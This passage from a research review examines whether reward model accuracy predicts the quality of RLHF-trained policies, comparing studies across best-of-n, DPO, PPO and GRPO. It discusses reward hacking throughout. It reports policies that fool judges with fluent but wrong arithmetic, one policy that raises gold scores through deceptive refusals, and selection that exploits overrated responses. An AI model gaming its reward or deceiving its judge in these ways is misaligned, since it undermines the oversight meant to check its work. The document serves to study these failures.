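The correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality depended on which prompts were used to measure accuracy. Under best-of-n, results on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts but only 0.24 with accuracy on coding prompts. Under PPO, matching the subject no longer helped, and the correlation within mathematics was just 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO because every update changes the whole policy. Rewording the test prompts also steadily weakened the correlation under PPO but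 had less effect under best-of-n.

The quality of the test responses mattered more than which model wrote them. Using responses from the starting policy gave a correlation of 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO, which was lower than with the original RewardBench responses in one case and slightly higher in the other. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs contained a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, they contained a very good response and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model must rank responses that are nearly all good.

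Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation by only 0.02 or 0.03. When annotators had a fixed number of comparisons to make, the extra responses helped with best-of-n but not significantly with PPO.

### What accuracy would predict if errors were random

Wen and colleagues also worked out how accuracy would relate to policy quality if the proxy's only fault were random noise, which slows the rise in the gold score without reversing it. For normally distributed gold scores with variance $\sigma_r^2$ and noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the real share of any gain in the proxy score is $d = \sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2)$, and the relation simplifies to

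$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}.$$

Under these assumptions, an accuracy of 60% means about 10% of the gain in the proxy score is real. The share rises to half at 75% accuracy and to about 90% at 90% accuracy. Two reward models with the same accuracy would then be equally good for selecting responses.

Accuracy did not always predict the best-of-n results. When the uncorrupted reward model served as gold, the gold score hardly fell as selection became stronger. When the gold model had been trained with 15% of its labels reversed, the score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first set. Accuracy measures how often a proxy is wrong, but the gold score a policy loses also depends on which responses those errors favour.

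### Human votes on the finished policies

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead of a learned gold model to judge the trained policies. They chose nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with offline DPO. The starting policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the preferred response was the one the reward model ranked highest, and the rejected response was drawn at random from its ranking. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained policies and three unmodified models.

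The best policy had a rating of 1,216 and the worst 1,172, which corresponds to a win rate of about 56%. The starting policy was at 1,178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect. A reward model's size was a poor guide to the quality of the policy it produced. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model reached 1,204, while the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version stayed at 1,173.

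Frick and colleagues compared 12 measures of a reward model in 12 domains with these ratings. Some measures used 16,038 earlier Arena votes between pairs of responses, while others used questions with checkable answers. Simple accuracy on the earlier votes predicted the ratings best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Scoring each reward model by its weaker subject categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole chatbots, instead of single responses, barely correlated with the ratings.

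Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. All nine reward models had been chosen for doing well on RewardBench, so this shows only that the benchmark no longer distinguished among strong models. With nine models, even the correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and it was among the highest of many the researchers calculated.

Frick and colleagues recommend accuracy and Wen and colleagues warn against relying on it, although both found almost the same correlation between accuracy and policy quality. At a correlation of 0.75, accuracy can be the best measure available, but policies whose reward models are equally accurate can still differ greatly in quality.

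Accuracy on RewardBench predicted policy quality in Wen and colleagues' study but not in Frick and colleagues', and the two studies used different labels. Wen and colleagues took only the prompts and responses from RewardBench, and labeled the better response with the gold model that would also grade the policy. Frick and colleagues used RewardBench's own labels, while Arena voters graded the policies. In both studies, accuracy was informative when the test labels came from the same source as the final grades.

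Offline DPO also makes policy quality easier to predict from static accuracy, because the reward model ranks the starting policy's responses only once and never scores what the policy generates later. Choosing the best of 16 responses as a training example is close to best-of-n sampling. Frick and colleagues caution that online methods such as PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

### Tests designed around overoptimisation

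Some researchers responded by redesigning the tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) introduced RewardMATH, in which a reward model must score one correct solution above several incorrect ones. The paper reports that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the quality of policies optimised against the reward models, while RewardBench scores correlate weakly. The correct and incorrect solutions should also be alike in everything but correctness. Otherwise a reward model can pass by recognising a difference in style, and a policy can later imitate that style to earn reward.

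Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, extended this approach by judging a test's design by how well it predicts overoptimisation. They also report that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of optimised policies. However, they advise test designers to treat the degree of overoptimisation as a useful tool, not the goal. A reward model can avoid overoptimisation yet barely improve the policy, so a test that measured only resistance to overoptimisation could favour a reward model that produces a worse policy.

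*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points to another possible weakness of benchmarks, that they measure only which response scores highest, not whether the scores are well calibrated.

### Strong prediction for best-of-n, weak for PPO

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. The reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing gives 25% instead of the 50% it would give with two responses.

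RewardBench 2 tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on these tasks was 0.87. Scores on the mathematics section predicted results on mathematics and coding tasks particularly well, which agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicts best-of-n results better when the test and the task cover the same subject.

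The results were different with PPO, which Malik and colleagues used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 of the reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training, and a published version of it trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 tended to give worse policies. Above a score of about 50, higher scores made little difference, and reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave policies that performed about as well as the DPO version.

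That held only for reward models that were well matched to the policy. Policies often failed to improve when trained with some high-scoring reward models that had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Both lines descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and still found the gap. Scores on other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly.

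The policy and the judge probably don't always need to share a lineage. Liu and colleagues raised a Llama policy's gold scores using judges built on Qwen3, although the policy achieved those scores through deceptive refusals. The PPO experiments also use each run's best checkpoint, which hides any later decline.

### Comparisons from 2026

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker relation under reinforcement learning. They trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, repeating every run three times. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Another reward model, ArmoRM, provided the gold scores for measuring accuracy and grading the policies. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the improvement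 in gold score was below 0.4 for every policy and sometimes negative.

The result may be weak because the 13 reward models differed in many ways besides their RewardBench 2 scores. Those scores covered a wide range by design, so a lack of variety in them doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues' reward models, by contrast, shared a starting point and differed only in how many of their labels were wrong, so accuracy was the main thing that could affect the policy.

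Shang and colleagues also tested a modified accuracy that ignores ranking errors unlikely to affect training. Suppose a reward model gives the better of two responses 0.2 and the worse one 0.5, while the policy's own responses to that prompt average 0.7. The order is wrong, but training discourages responses that score below the policy's average, so it would discourage both. The modified measure counts this pair as correct. It usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest modified accuracy usually lost less of the possible improvement. Its correlations with policy quality still stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

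The same pattern appeared with another set of prompts, with a different gold model, and with a GPT model as the grader, so it does not depend on one choice of gold.

For generative reward models, checking the reasoning may help predict policy quality more than refining the accuracy measure. *R-Align* (2026) compared policies trained with several such models and found that the accuracy of the models' verdicts predicted policy performance poorly. A score that also included how well the models' reasons agreed with reference reasons predicted it much better. Measured on HelpSteer3, this score had a Pearson correlation of 0.947 with the policies' average performance.

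Benchmarks for particular uses have had modest success at predicting policy quality. Scores on *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values correspond to only nine reward models, so the difference could easily be chance. *PRMB* also graded the chosen responses only by their textual similarity to a counsellor's reply. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual's preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks do.

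### Judges of arithmetic

All but a few of these studies rely on a model or a voter to judge policy quality. Haosen Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) instead uses GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where the gold standard is whether the final answer is right. Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO. Each reward came from a frozen, untuned judge that was given the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, and it rose with the judge's confidence that the solution was correct.

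Wang measured the judges by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. This is a form of pairwise accuracy, and he measured it on answers by the starting policies. He also fixed a threshold at which each judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers, and followed the share of wrong answers that passed it. If that share was $\text{FPR}_0$ at the start and $\text{FPR}$ later, the fooled fraction is

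$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}.$$

With the 7B Qwen2.5 judge and the smaller policy, the share rose from 16% to 47%, so $h$ was 0.37. The table gives the average fooled fraction between steps 101 and 150, and the policy's accuracy on 200 held-out problems.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Fooled fraction | Largest gain in accuracy | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
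| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.374 | +0.026 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.673 | +0.032 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.853 | −0.018 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.834 | −0.021 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.989 | −0.038 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.975 | +0.015 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
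| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.414 | +0.034 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.654 | +0.030 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.980 | +0.003 | 0.61 → 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.802 | −0.005 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.965 | +0.037 | 0.61 → 0.43 |

Across the 12 settings, policies tended to fool judges with higher AUC less. The Spearman correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Accuracy stayed steady under the 7B Qwen2.5 judge but fell sharply under some of the weakest judges.

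No setting gained more than 0.04 in accuracy on average across its runs, even at its best point. As a control, Wang trained the same policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 0.054, with an interval of 0.013 to 0.096. The smaller one gained 0.022, which is too little to distinguish from zero, so its failure to improve under the judges may not have been due to the judges. The larger policy's result under the judges is more informative because that policy did improve with the correct answers, but with 200 problems and two to four runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a small gain.

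A judge can rank most answers correctly and still accept a fluent solution with one wrong sum. The policies could get wrong answers accepted without writing anything strange. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger policy worked out these numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge gave the solution a score of 0.82.

### Which uses accuracy suits

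The table brings together the correlations between accuracy and policy quality.

| Study | Reward models | Policy method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Best-of-n | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| *PRMB* | 9 | Best-of-n | 0.70 and 0.63 (Spearman) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Offline DPO | 0.77 (Pearson) |
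| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | PPO | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Rough signal among low scorers only |
| Shang and colleagues | 13, with four policies | RLOO | Below 0.4, sometimes negative (Spearman) |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because a correlation depends on how widely the reward models' scores vary. If the relation behind the 0.87 is linear with equal scatter throughout, the correlation would be about 0.66 among reward models with half the spread in scores, and about 0.40 among those with a quarter of the spread. Checkpoints of one tuned judge have a similarly narrow spread, so accuracy is a weaker guide for choosing between them, even for best-of-n.

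So for best-of-n, it is reasonable to choose the reward model with the clearly highest accuracy, provided that the test prompts resemble those it will be used on and the labels reflect the preferences the policy is meant to satisfy. The same is probably true for offline DPO, though the evidence is a single study of nine models.

For reinforcement learning, accuracy is more useful for ruling out poor reward models than for ranking good ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using that model. For a developer with gold labels, that would mean fine-tuning a reward model from the same model lineage as the policy, on prompts like those the policy will train on.

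## Why can agreement rise while the policy does not improve?

Agreement with gold can rise without improving the policy because a static test measures agreement on a fixed set of responses and weights every error equally. Training moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the test, especially ones the reward model overrates. Some errors also distort the policy's updates much more than others. Even if a reward model ranks every response correctly, the policy can still improve slowly when the scores barely differ. Researchers have observed each of these effects in experiments with human labels or a learned gold model, but the story-writing experiments did not measure them, so it is unclear which of them explains those results.

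### Responses the gold labels did not cover

Gold labels determine a reward model's behaviour only on text like the labelled text, so two reward models can learn the same labels equally well and still disagree on other text. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same human labels to get 25 reward models, and repeated the process at three model sizes and on three tasks.

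The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out examples from the same data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on an assistant's replies, with standard deviations below one point. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds were each used to pick the best of 16 new responses, their picks differed more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

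Some of those differences are harmless, since 16 responses may include several good ones. It is more worrying that reward models' rankings grew less alike during reinforcement learning, especially under a weak KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues had the policy write five summaries of each test post every 2,000 steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. When two models rank two summaries in opposite orders, one model must be wrong. If they disagree on 40% of pairs of summaries, their average error rate is at least 20%, whatever their accuracy on the original test.

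More labels of the same kind may not solve this. Suppose the gold labels favor longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". If the starting policy's answers are 100 to 250 words long, "longer is better" matches the gold label on every pair, however many labels the developer collects. Once training pushes every answer past 300 words, that rule disagrees with the gold label on every pair.

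Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this argument formally. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model that best fits gold on the starting policy's responses, and $\theta^*$ the one that best fits gold on the current policy's. By definition, the loss on the current policy's responses satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta^*),$$

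and unlimited labels from the starting policy lead only to $\theta^\circ$. The gap arises because the reward model cannot represent gold exactly, so it has to compromise, and the best compromise depends on the text.

One correction that needs no new labels is to refit the reward model several times during training, giving more weight to the labelled pairs whose responses the current policy is more likely to write. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, this raised the gold win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% under ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds.

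This supports the theory less than it seems to. The method also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5% and the full method 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came without a new reward model. The weights were also nearly uniform, because Ackermann and colleagues stabilized them by raising each probability ratio to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014.

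More direct evidence comes from measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on gold-labelled responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. It agreed with gold on 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. A second model, trained on the policy's own responses, agreed on 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs. A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would have chosen the first model because it scored 13 points higher there, although it was 7 points less accurate on the policy's responses, which it would have to score during training.

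*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tracked a gold-trained reward model during policy training. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current summaries fell towards 50%, the level of guessing. Part of the fall may reflect harder comparisons, since a trained policy's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. But the gold score also collapsed, while the proxy score kept rising.

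Accuracy does not always fall like this. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's rewards with an answer key on all 25,600 responses in each training run. With the paper's new reward, the average reward understated the policy's true accuracy by 0.04 to 0.06 throughout all 100 steps. However, the run was short and the questions had known answers.

The story experiments have no such measurement. Raychev and colleagues tried to reconstruct how often the judges agreed with gold on the policy's stories, but they do not rely on the result because the records did not identify individual prompts and responses. They suggest that on unfamiliar text a tuned judge may revert to the preferences of the model it started from. One could test this by comparing gold with the 32-billion-parameter model they tuned to make it, first on human stories and then on the policy's early and late stories.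 If the two agreed more on the late stories, the effect of tuning would probably be fading.

### Optimisation favours overrated responses

A reward model can be accurate on the policy's own responses and still select bad ones. Suppose it gives its highest score to the worst 1% of responses and ranks the rest correctly. It then misjudges a random pair when exactly one of the two belongs to that 1%, which happens with probability

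$$2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0198.$$

Its accuracy is therefore about 98%. Best-of-n, however, returns a bad response whenever the sample contains one. For n = 100, the probability of that is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.634.$$

At n = 16 it is only 15%, and at n = 500 it is over 99%.

Suppose another reward model gives its lowest score to the best 1% of responses and ranks the rest correctly. It is also 98% accurate, but best-of-100 typically returns a response near the 98th percentile. A test on 1,000 pairs would show about 20 errors for either model, but best-of-n selects the responses that the first model overrates and passes over those that the second underrates. If the test used human-written text that contained nothing like the overrated responses, the first model could score 100%.

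Less extreme errors can also make selection backfire. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes best-of-n by comparing the highest-scoring correct responses with the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, selection can backfire when the incorrect responses' scores vary widely.

For example, suppose half the responses are correct. The correct responses' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the incorrect responses' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A correct response outscores an incorrect one 67% of the time, and choosing the higher-scoring of two responses raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 59%. But 94% of the responses that score above 4 are incorrect, and choosing the highest-scoring of 100 responses gives a correct answer only about 10% of the time.

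*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a winner's curse, because the highest score in a large sample is likely to be an overestimate. Its "hacking threshold" is the point beyond which stronger selection reduces the true reward. Depending on the reward model, the true reward may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall before it rises.

Eisenstein and colleagues observed the winner's curse in reward models trained on human preferences. Each model scored its own best-of-n choices higher than the other reward models did. Models that shared its pretraining seed scored those choices higher than models with different seeds did, so they probably shared some of its errors. Using larger reward models did not remove the gap.

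Combining five reward models helped, especially when they had different pretraining seeds, but it could not correct errors they all made. Policies trained to write factual summaries still made them too short, and those trained for general summary quality still made them too long.

Reinforcement learning exploits rare errors more slowly than best-of-n does. Shang and colleagues prove that if a reward model differs from the gold reward only on responses that are sufficiently unlikely under the initial policy, training on either one gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. They assume a simplified policy and exact gradients. The maximum initial probability they allow for these responses also shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee is of little use for long runs.

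A policy with only two possible responses shows why the delay occurs. Suppose the reward model gives 1 to the bad response and 0 to the good one. The update to each response is proportional to its current probability, so the probability of a rare bad response grows slowly at first and then faster. If the bad response starts at 0.1%, it takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as it would from 1%.

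GRPO may shorten this delay. If 1% of responses are bad, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one. When one response scores far above seven others with similar scores, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of about 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

### How low must the error be?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) state the general problem in the title of their paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. Regret here is the gap between the trained policy's gold score and the best achievable score. The relevant conditions appear even with a single prompt.

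Let $D$ be the distribution of labelled responses, and let $\epsilon$ be the average absolute difference between the reward model's score and gold's on $D$. Suppose that no policy under consideration makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as it is under $D$. The average error on any such policy's responses is then at most $C\epsilon$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest proxy score, $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest gold score, and $J_r$ and $J_g$ the average proxy and gold scores. Then

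$$J_g(\hat\pi) \ge J_r(\hat\pi) - C\epsilon \ge J_r(\pi^*) - C\epsilon \ge J_g(\pi^*) - 2C\epsilon.$$

The regret is therefore at most $2C\epsilon$. With scores between 0 and 1 and an average error $\epsilon$ of 0.01, this bound is 0.1 if $C$ is 5 and 1 if $C$ is 50. A bound of 1 is uninformative because the regret can't exceed 1 anyway. Fine-tuning on gold labels lowers $\epsilon$, but policy training can raise $C$ at the same time.

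Without a limit on $C$, a reward model with a tiny average error can still lead to the worst possible policy. Suppose the worst response has a probability of 0.001 under $D$, and the reward model scores it above everything else. The average error is only about 0.001, but the policy that maximises the proxy score always gives that response. For any average error above zero, some distribution of labelled responses allows this.

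A KL penalty limits the damage but does not prevent it. A policy that starts at $D$ can give the worst response half the time at a KL divergence of only 2.8. Best-of-16, a mild form of selection, has a KL divergence of 1.8.

### Some errors distort the update more than others

The effect of a wrong label on the policy depends on the pair that carries it. Raychev and colleagues show this for DPO with a short identity. For a pair in which gold prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$, let

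$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

This margin grows as the policy learns gold's preference. With gold's label, the DPO loss is $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. With the label reversed, it is $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Since $\sigma(u)/\sigma(-u) = e^u$, subtracting one from the other gives

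$$\ell_- - \ell_+ = \beta\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla\ell_- - \nabla\ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla\Delta.$$

A wrong label therefore changes the gradient by $\beta$ times the gradient of the margin, $\nabla\Delta$. The factor $\beta$ is the same for every pair, but $\nabla\Delta$ varies in size and direction. If two stories are identical until their last sentence, everything before that sentence cancels out of $\Delta$, so a wrong label can affect only how the policy ends the story.

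The effect of a judge's errors on the policy depends on their direction as well as their number. Suppose two judges each mislabel 100 of 1,000 pairs, and each wrong label shifts the total update by one unit. If the first judge's errors are unrelated, so that their shifts are at right angles to one another, the combined shift is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units. If the second judge's errors all come from preferring stories with a twist ending, their shifts may all point the same way and add up to 100 units. Both judges are 90% accurate, but the second judge's errors consistently push the policy toward twist endings.

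The story experiments discarded pairs on which a judge's verdicts in the two orders cancelled out, which also changes the training signal. Suppose two judges are each right in 80% of individual verdicts. One makes independent errors in the two orders, so it is right both times on 64% of pairs and wrong both times on 4%. Training drops the remaining 32%, and 94% of the labels it keeps are correct. The other judge always repeats its verdict when the order changes, so training keeps every pair and only 80% of the labels are correct.

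The first judge provides fewer but cleaner labels, and it probably loses many of the close comparisons, from which a good policy might learn the most. Raychev and colleagues say these effects may explain their results, but they can't test this because they didn't keep the gradients and margins for individual pairs.

In policy-gradient methods, the sign of a response's advantage determines whether the update makes that response more or less likely. Suppose a policy produces four responses equally often, with gold scores of 0, 7, 8 and 9. One judge swaps the scores of the two best responses, and another swaps those of the two worst, so each ranks five of the six pairs correctly. In the simplest policy, with a separate adjustable weight for each response, the average gold score initially rises at a rate proportional to $\sum_j \hat A_j A_j$, where $\hat A_j$ is the judge's advantage for response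 $j$ and $A_j$ is the advantage under the gold scores.

| Scores from | Advantages | Pairs ranked correctly | Initial rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | −6, 1, 2, 3 | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Judge that swaps the two best | −6, 1, 3, 2 | 5 of 6 | 98% |
| Judge that swaps the two worst | 1, −6, 2, 3 | 5 of 6 | 2% |

The last judge reverses two signs. Its scores encourage the terrible response and strongly discourage a good one, which cancels nearly all the progress from the other two responses. Reversed signs don't always slow progress this much. With gold scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, swapping the middle two reverses two signs and swapping the top two reverses none, but after either swap the policy initially improves at 80% of the rate it would under the gold scores.

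Ono and colleagues measured these sign errors by comparing the reward model's advantages with gold's during training. The share of responses with the wrong sign grew as an ordinary run continued. They then tried to give less weight to responses whose sign was unreliable. Let $h_j$ be the reward model's internal representation of response $j$, and $\bar h$ the average for its group. The smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would bring the advantage to zero has length

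$$\rho_j = \frac{|\hat A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\rho_j$, where $\epsilon$ is now a chosen amount of uncertainty about the reward model. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a response with $\rho_j = 0.5$ keeps 80% of its advantage. A response with $\rho_j = 0.05$ has its advantage multiplied by −1, which reverses the update.

On summaries, the method raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy's gold win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%. It made no clear difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, whose win rate was 66.9% before and 66.0% after. Ono and colleagues assume without proof that wrong signs often cause reward hacking. In the Pythia experiment, the method also kept the policy closer to its starting point, where the reward model was more accurate, so correcting signs may not explain the whole gain.

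Some reward model errors can even speed up policy training. Shang and colleagues consider a mediocre response that the policy already writes often and an excellent one that it rarely writes. Suppose their gold scores are 0.8 and 1, every other response scores −1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 10% and 0.1% for the two responses. The average score is then −0.82, so both have large positive advantages. But each update is also proportional to the response's probability, which makes the mediocre response's first update 89 times as large. The policy can settle on the mediocre response and take a very long time to find the better one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score avoids this delay. Training on gold scores is therefore not always fastest, though the proof again relies on a simplified policy.

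### Accurate scores can be too flat

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues measure those gaps by the reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's responses to one prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big].$$

If the variance of the proxy reward is small, nearly every response scores close to the average, so the policy updates are small. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the average initial variance. This lower bound holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy reward.

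Suppose one reward model scores three equally likely responses 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both models rank the responses identically, but the second model's variance is 1,600 times smaller, so the minimum time in the theorem is about 12 times as long. Multiplying the second model's scores by 40 would fix this example. It would not be enough if that model also had large gaps between responses that the policy almost never writes, because its scores would then vary widely on a broad test but barely differ among the responses the policy usually writes.

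In an extreme case, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can improve a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate model gives a high enough score to one good response. The proof uses a policy with a separate adjustable weight for every response. Razin and colleagues also show that the best reward model depends on the policy, because a reward model's scores may vary little across one policy's responses but widely across another's.

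They tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on gold labels, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy's own responses. They also made a flat version of the gold model by shrinking the gaps between its scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, with all scores on a common scale.

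| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened gold | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Over six passes through the training prompts, the policy trained on the flattened gold reward improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the trained reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward. With longer training, the benefit of the proxy reward models levelled off sooner, and the gold score could fall.

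After one pass, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in gold score, while accuracy on the policy's responses had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation does not show that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six reward models and one was the artificial model with perfect accuracy and low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

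A reward model with high variance also needs to be accurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the model that had the highest variance for every policy raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and gold scores did not rise to match. Variance is irrelevant for best-of-n, which selects a response using only the order of the scores.

Small gaps between scores probably can't explain the results of the two main studies, because online DPO uses only the judge's choice between two stories and GRPO rescales the scores within each group.

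However, neither method can learn from responses that the judge scores exactly alike. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a better reward only partly improved the policy. The paper attributes this in part to some groups of responses where both the new reward and the one it replaced gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

### Which causes have been measured?

The table separates direct measurements from explanations that only fit the results of the two main studies. Eisenstein and colleagues measured reward models trained on human labels, while the other studies in the table used a learned gold model.

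| Cause | Direct measurement | Story and general-instruction experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the labels did not cover | Lower accuracy on the policy's responses (Razin and colleagues), falling during training (Ono and colleagues) | Fits the declines, but no usable measure of pairwise agreement during training |
| Selection of overrated responses | Reward models overrate their own best-of-n choices (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Fits the runs in which the judge's ratings rose while gold's fell |
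| Unequal effects of errors | Growing share of wrong advantage signs (Ono and colleagues) | Possible, but untested for DPO gradients and discarded pairs |
| Flat scores | Slow improvement with flattened gold (Razin and colleagues) | Unlikely for online DPO, possible for GRPO when scores tie |

All the direct measurements in the table come from scalar reward models, whereas both main studies used generative judges. The closest evidence on a tuned generative model comes from the mathematics verifier that Huang and colleagues studied. Its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's marks on the policy's own answers. This shows that the verifier failed on new text, but not whether the policy's answers had moved beyond the labelled examples or had exploited errors the verifier made from the start.

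## Does it help to collect gold labels on the policy's own outputs?

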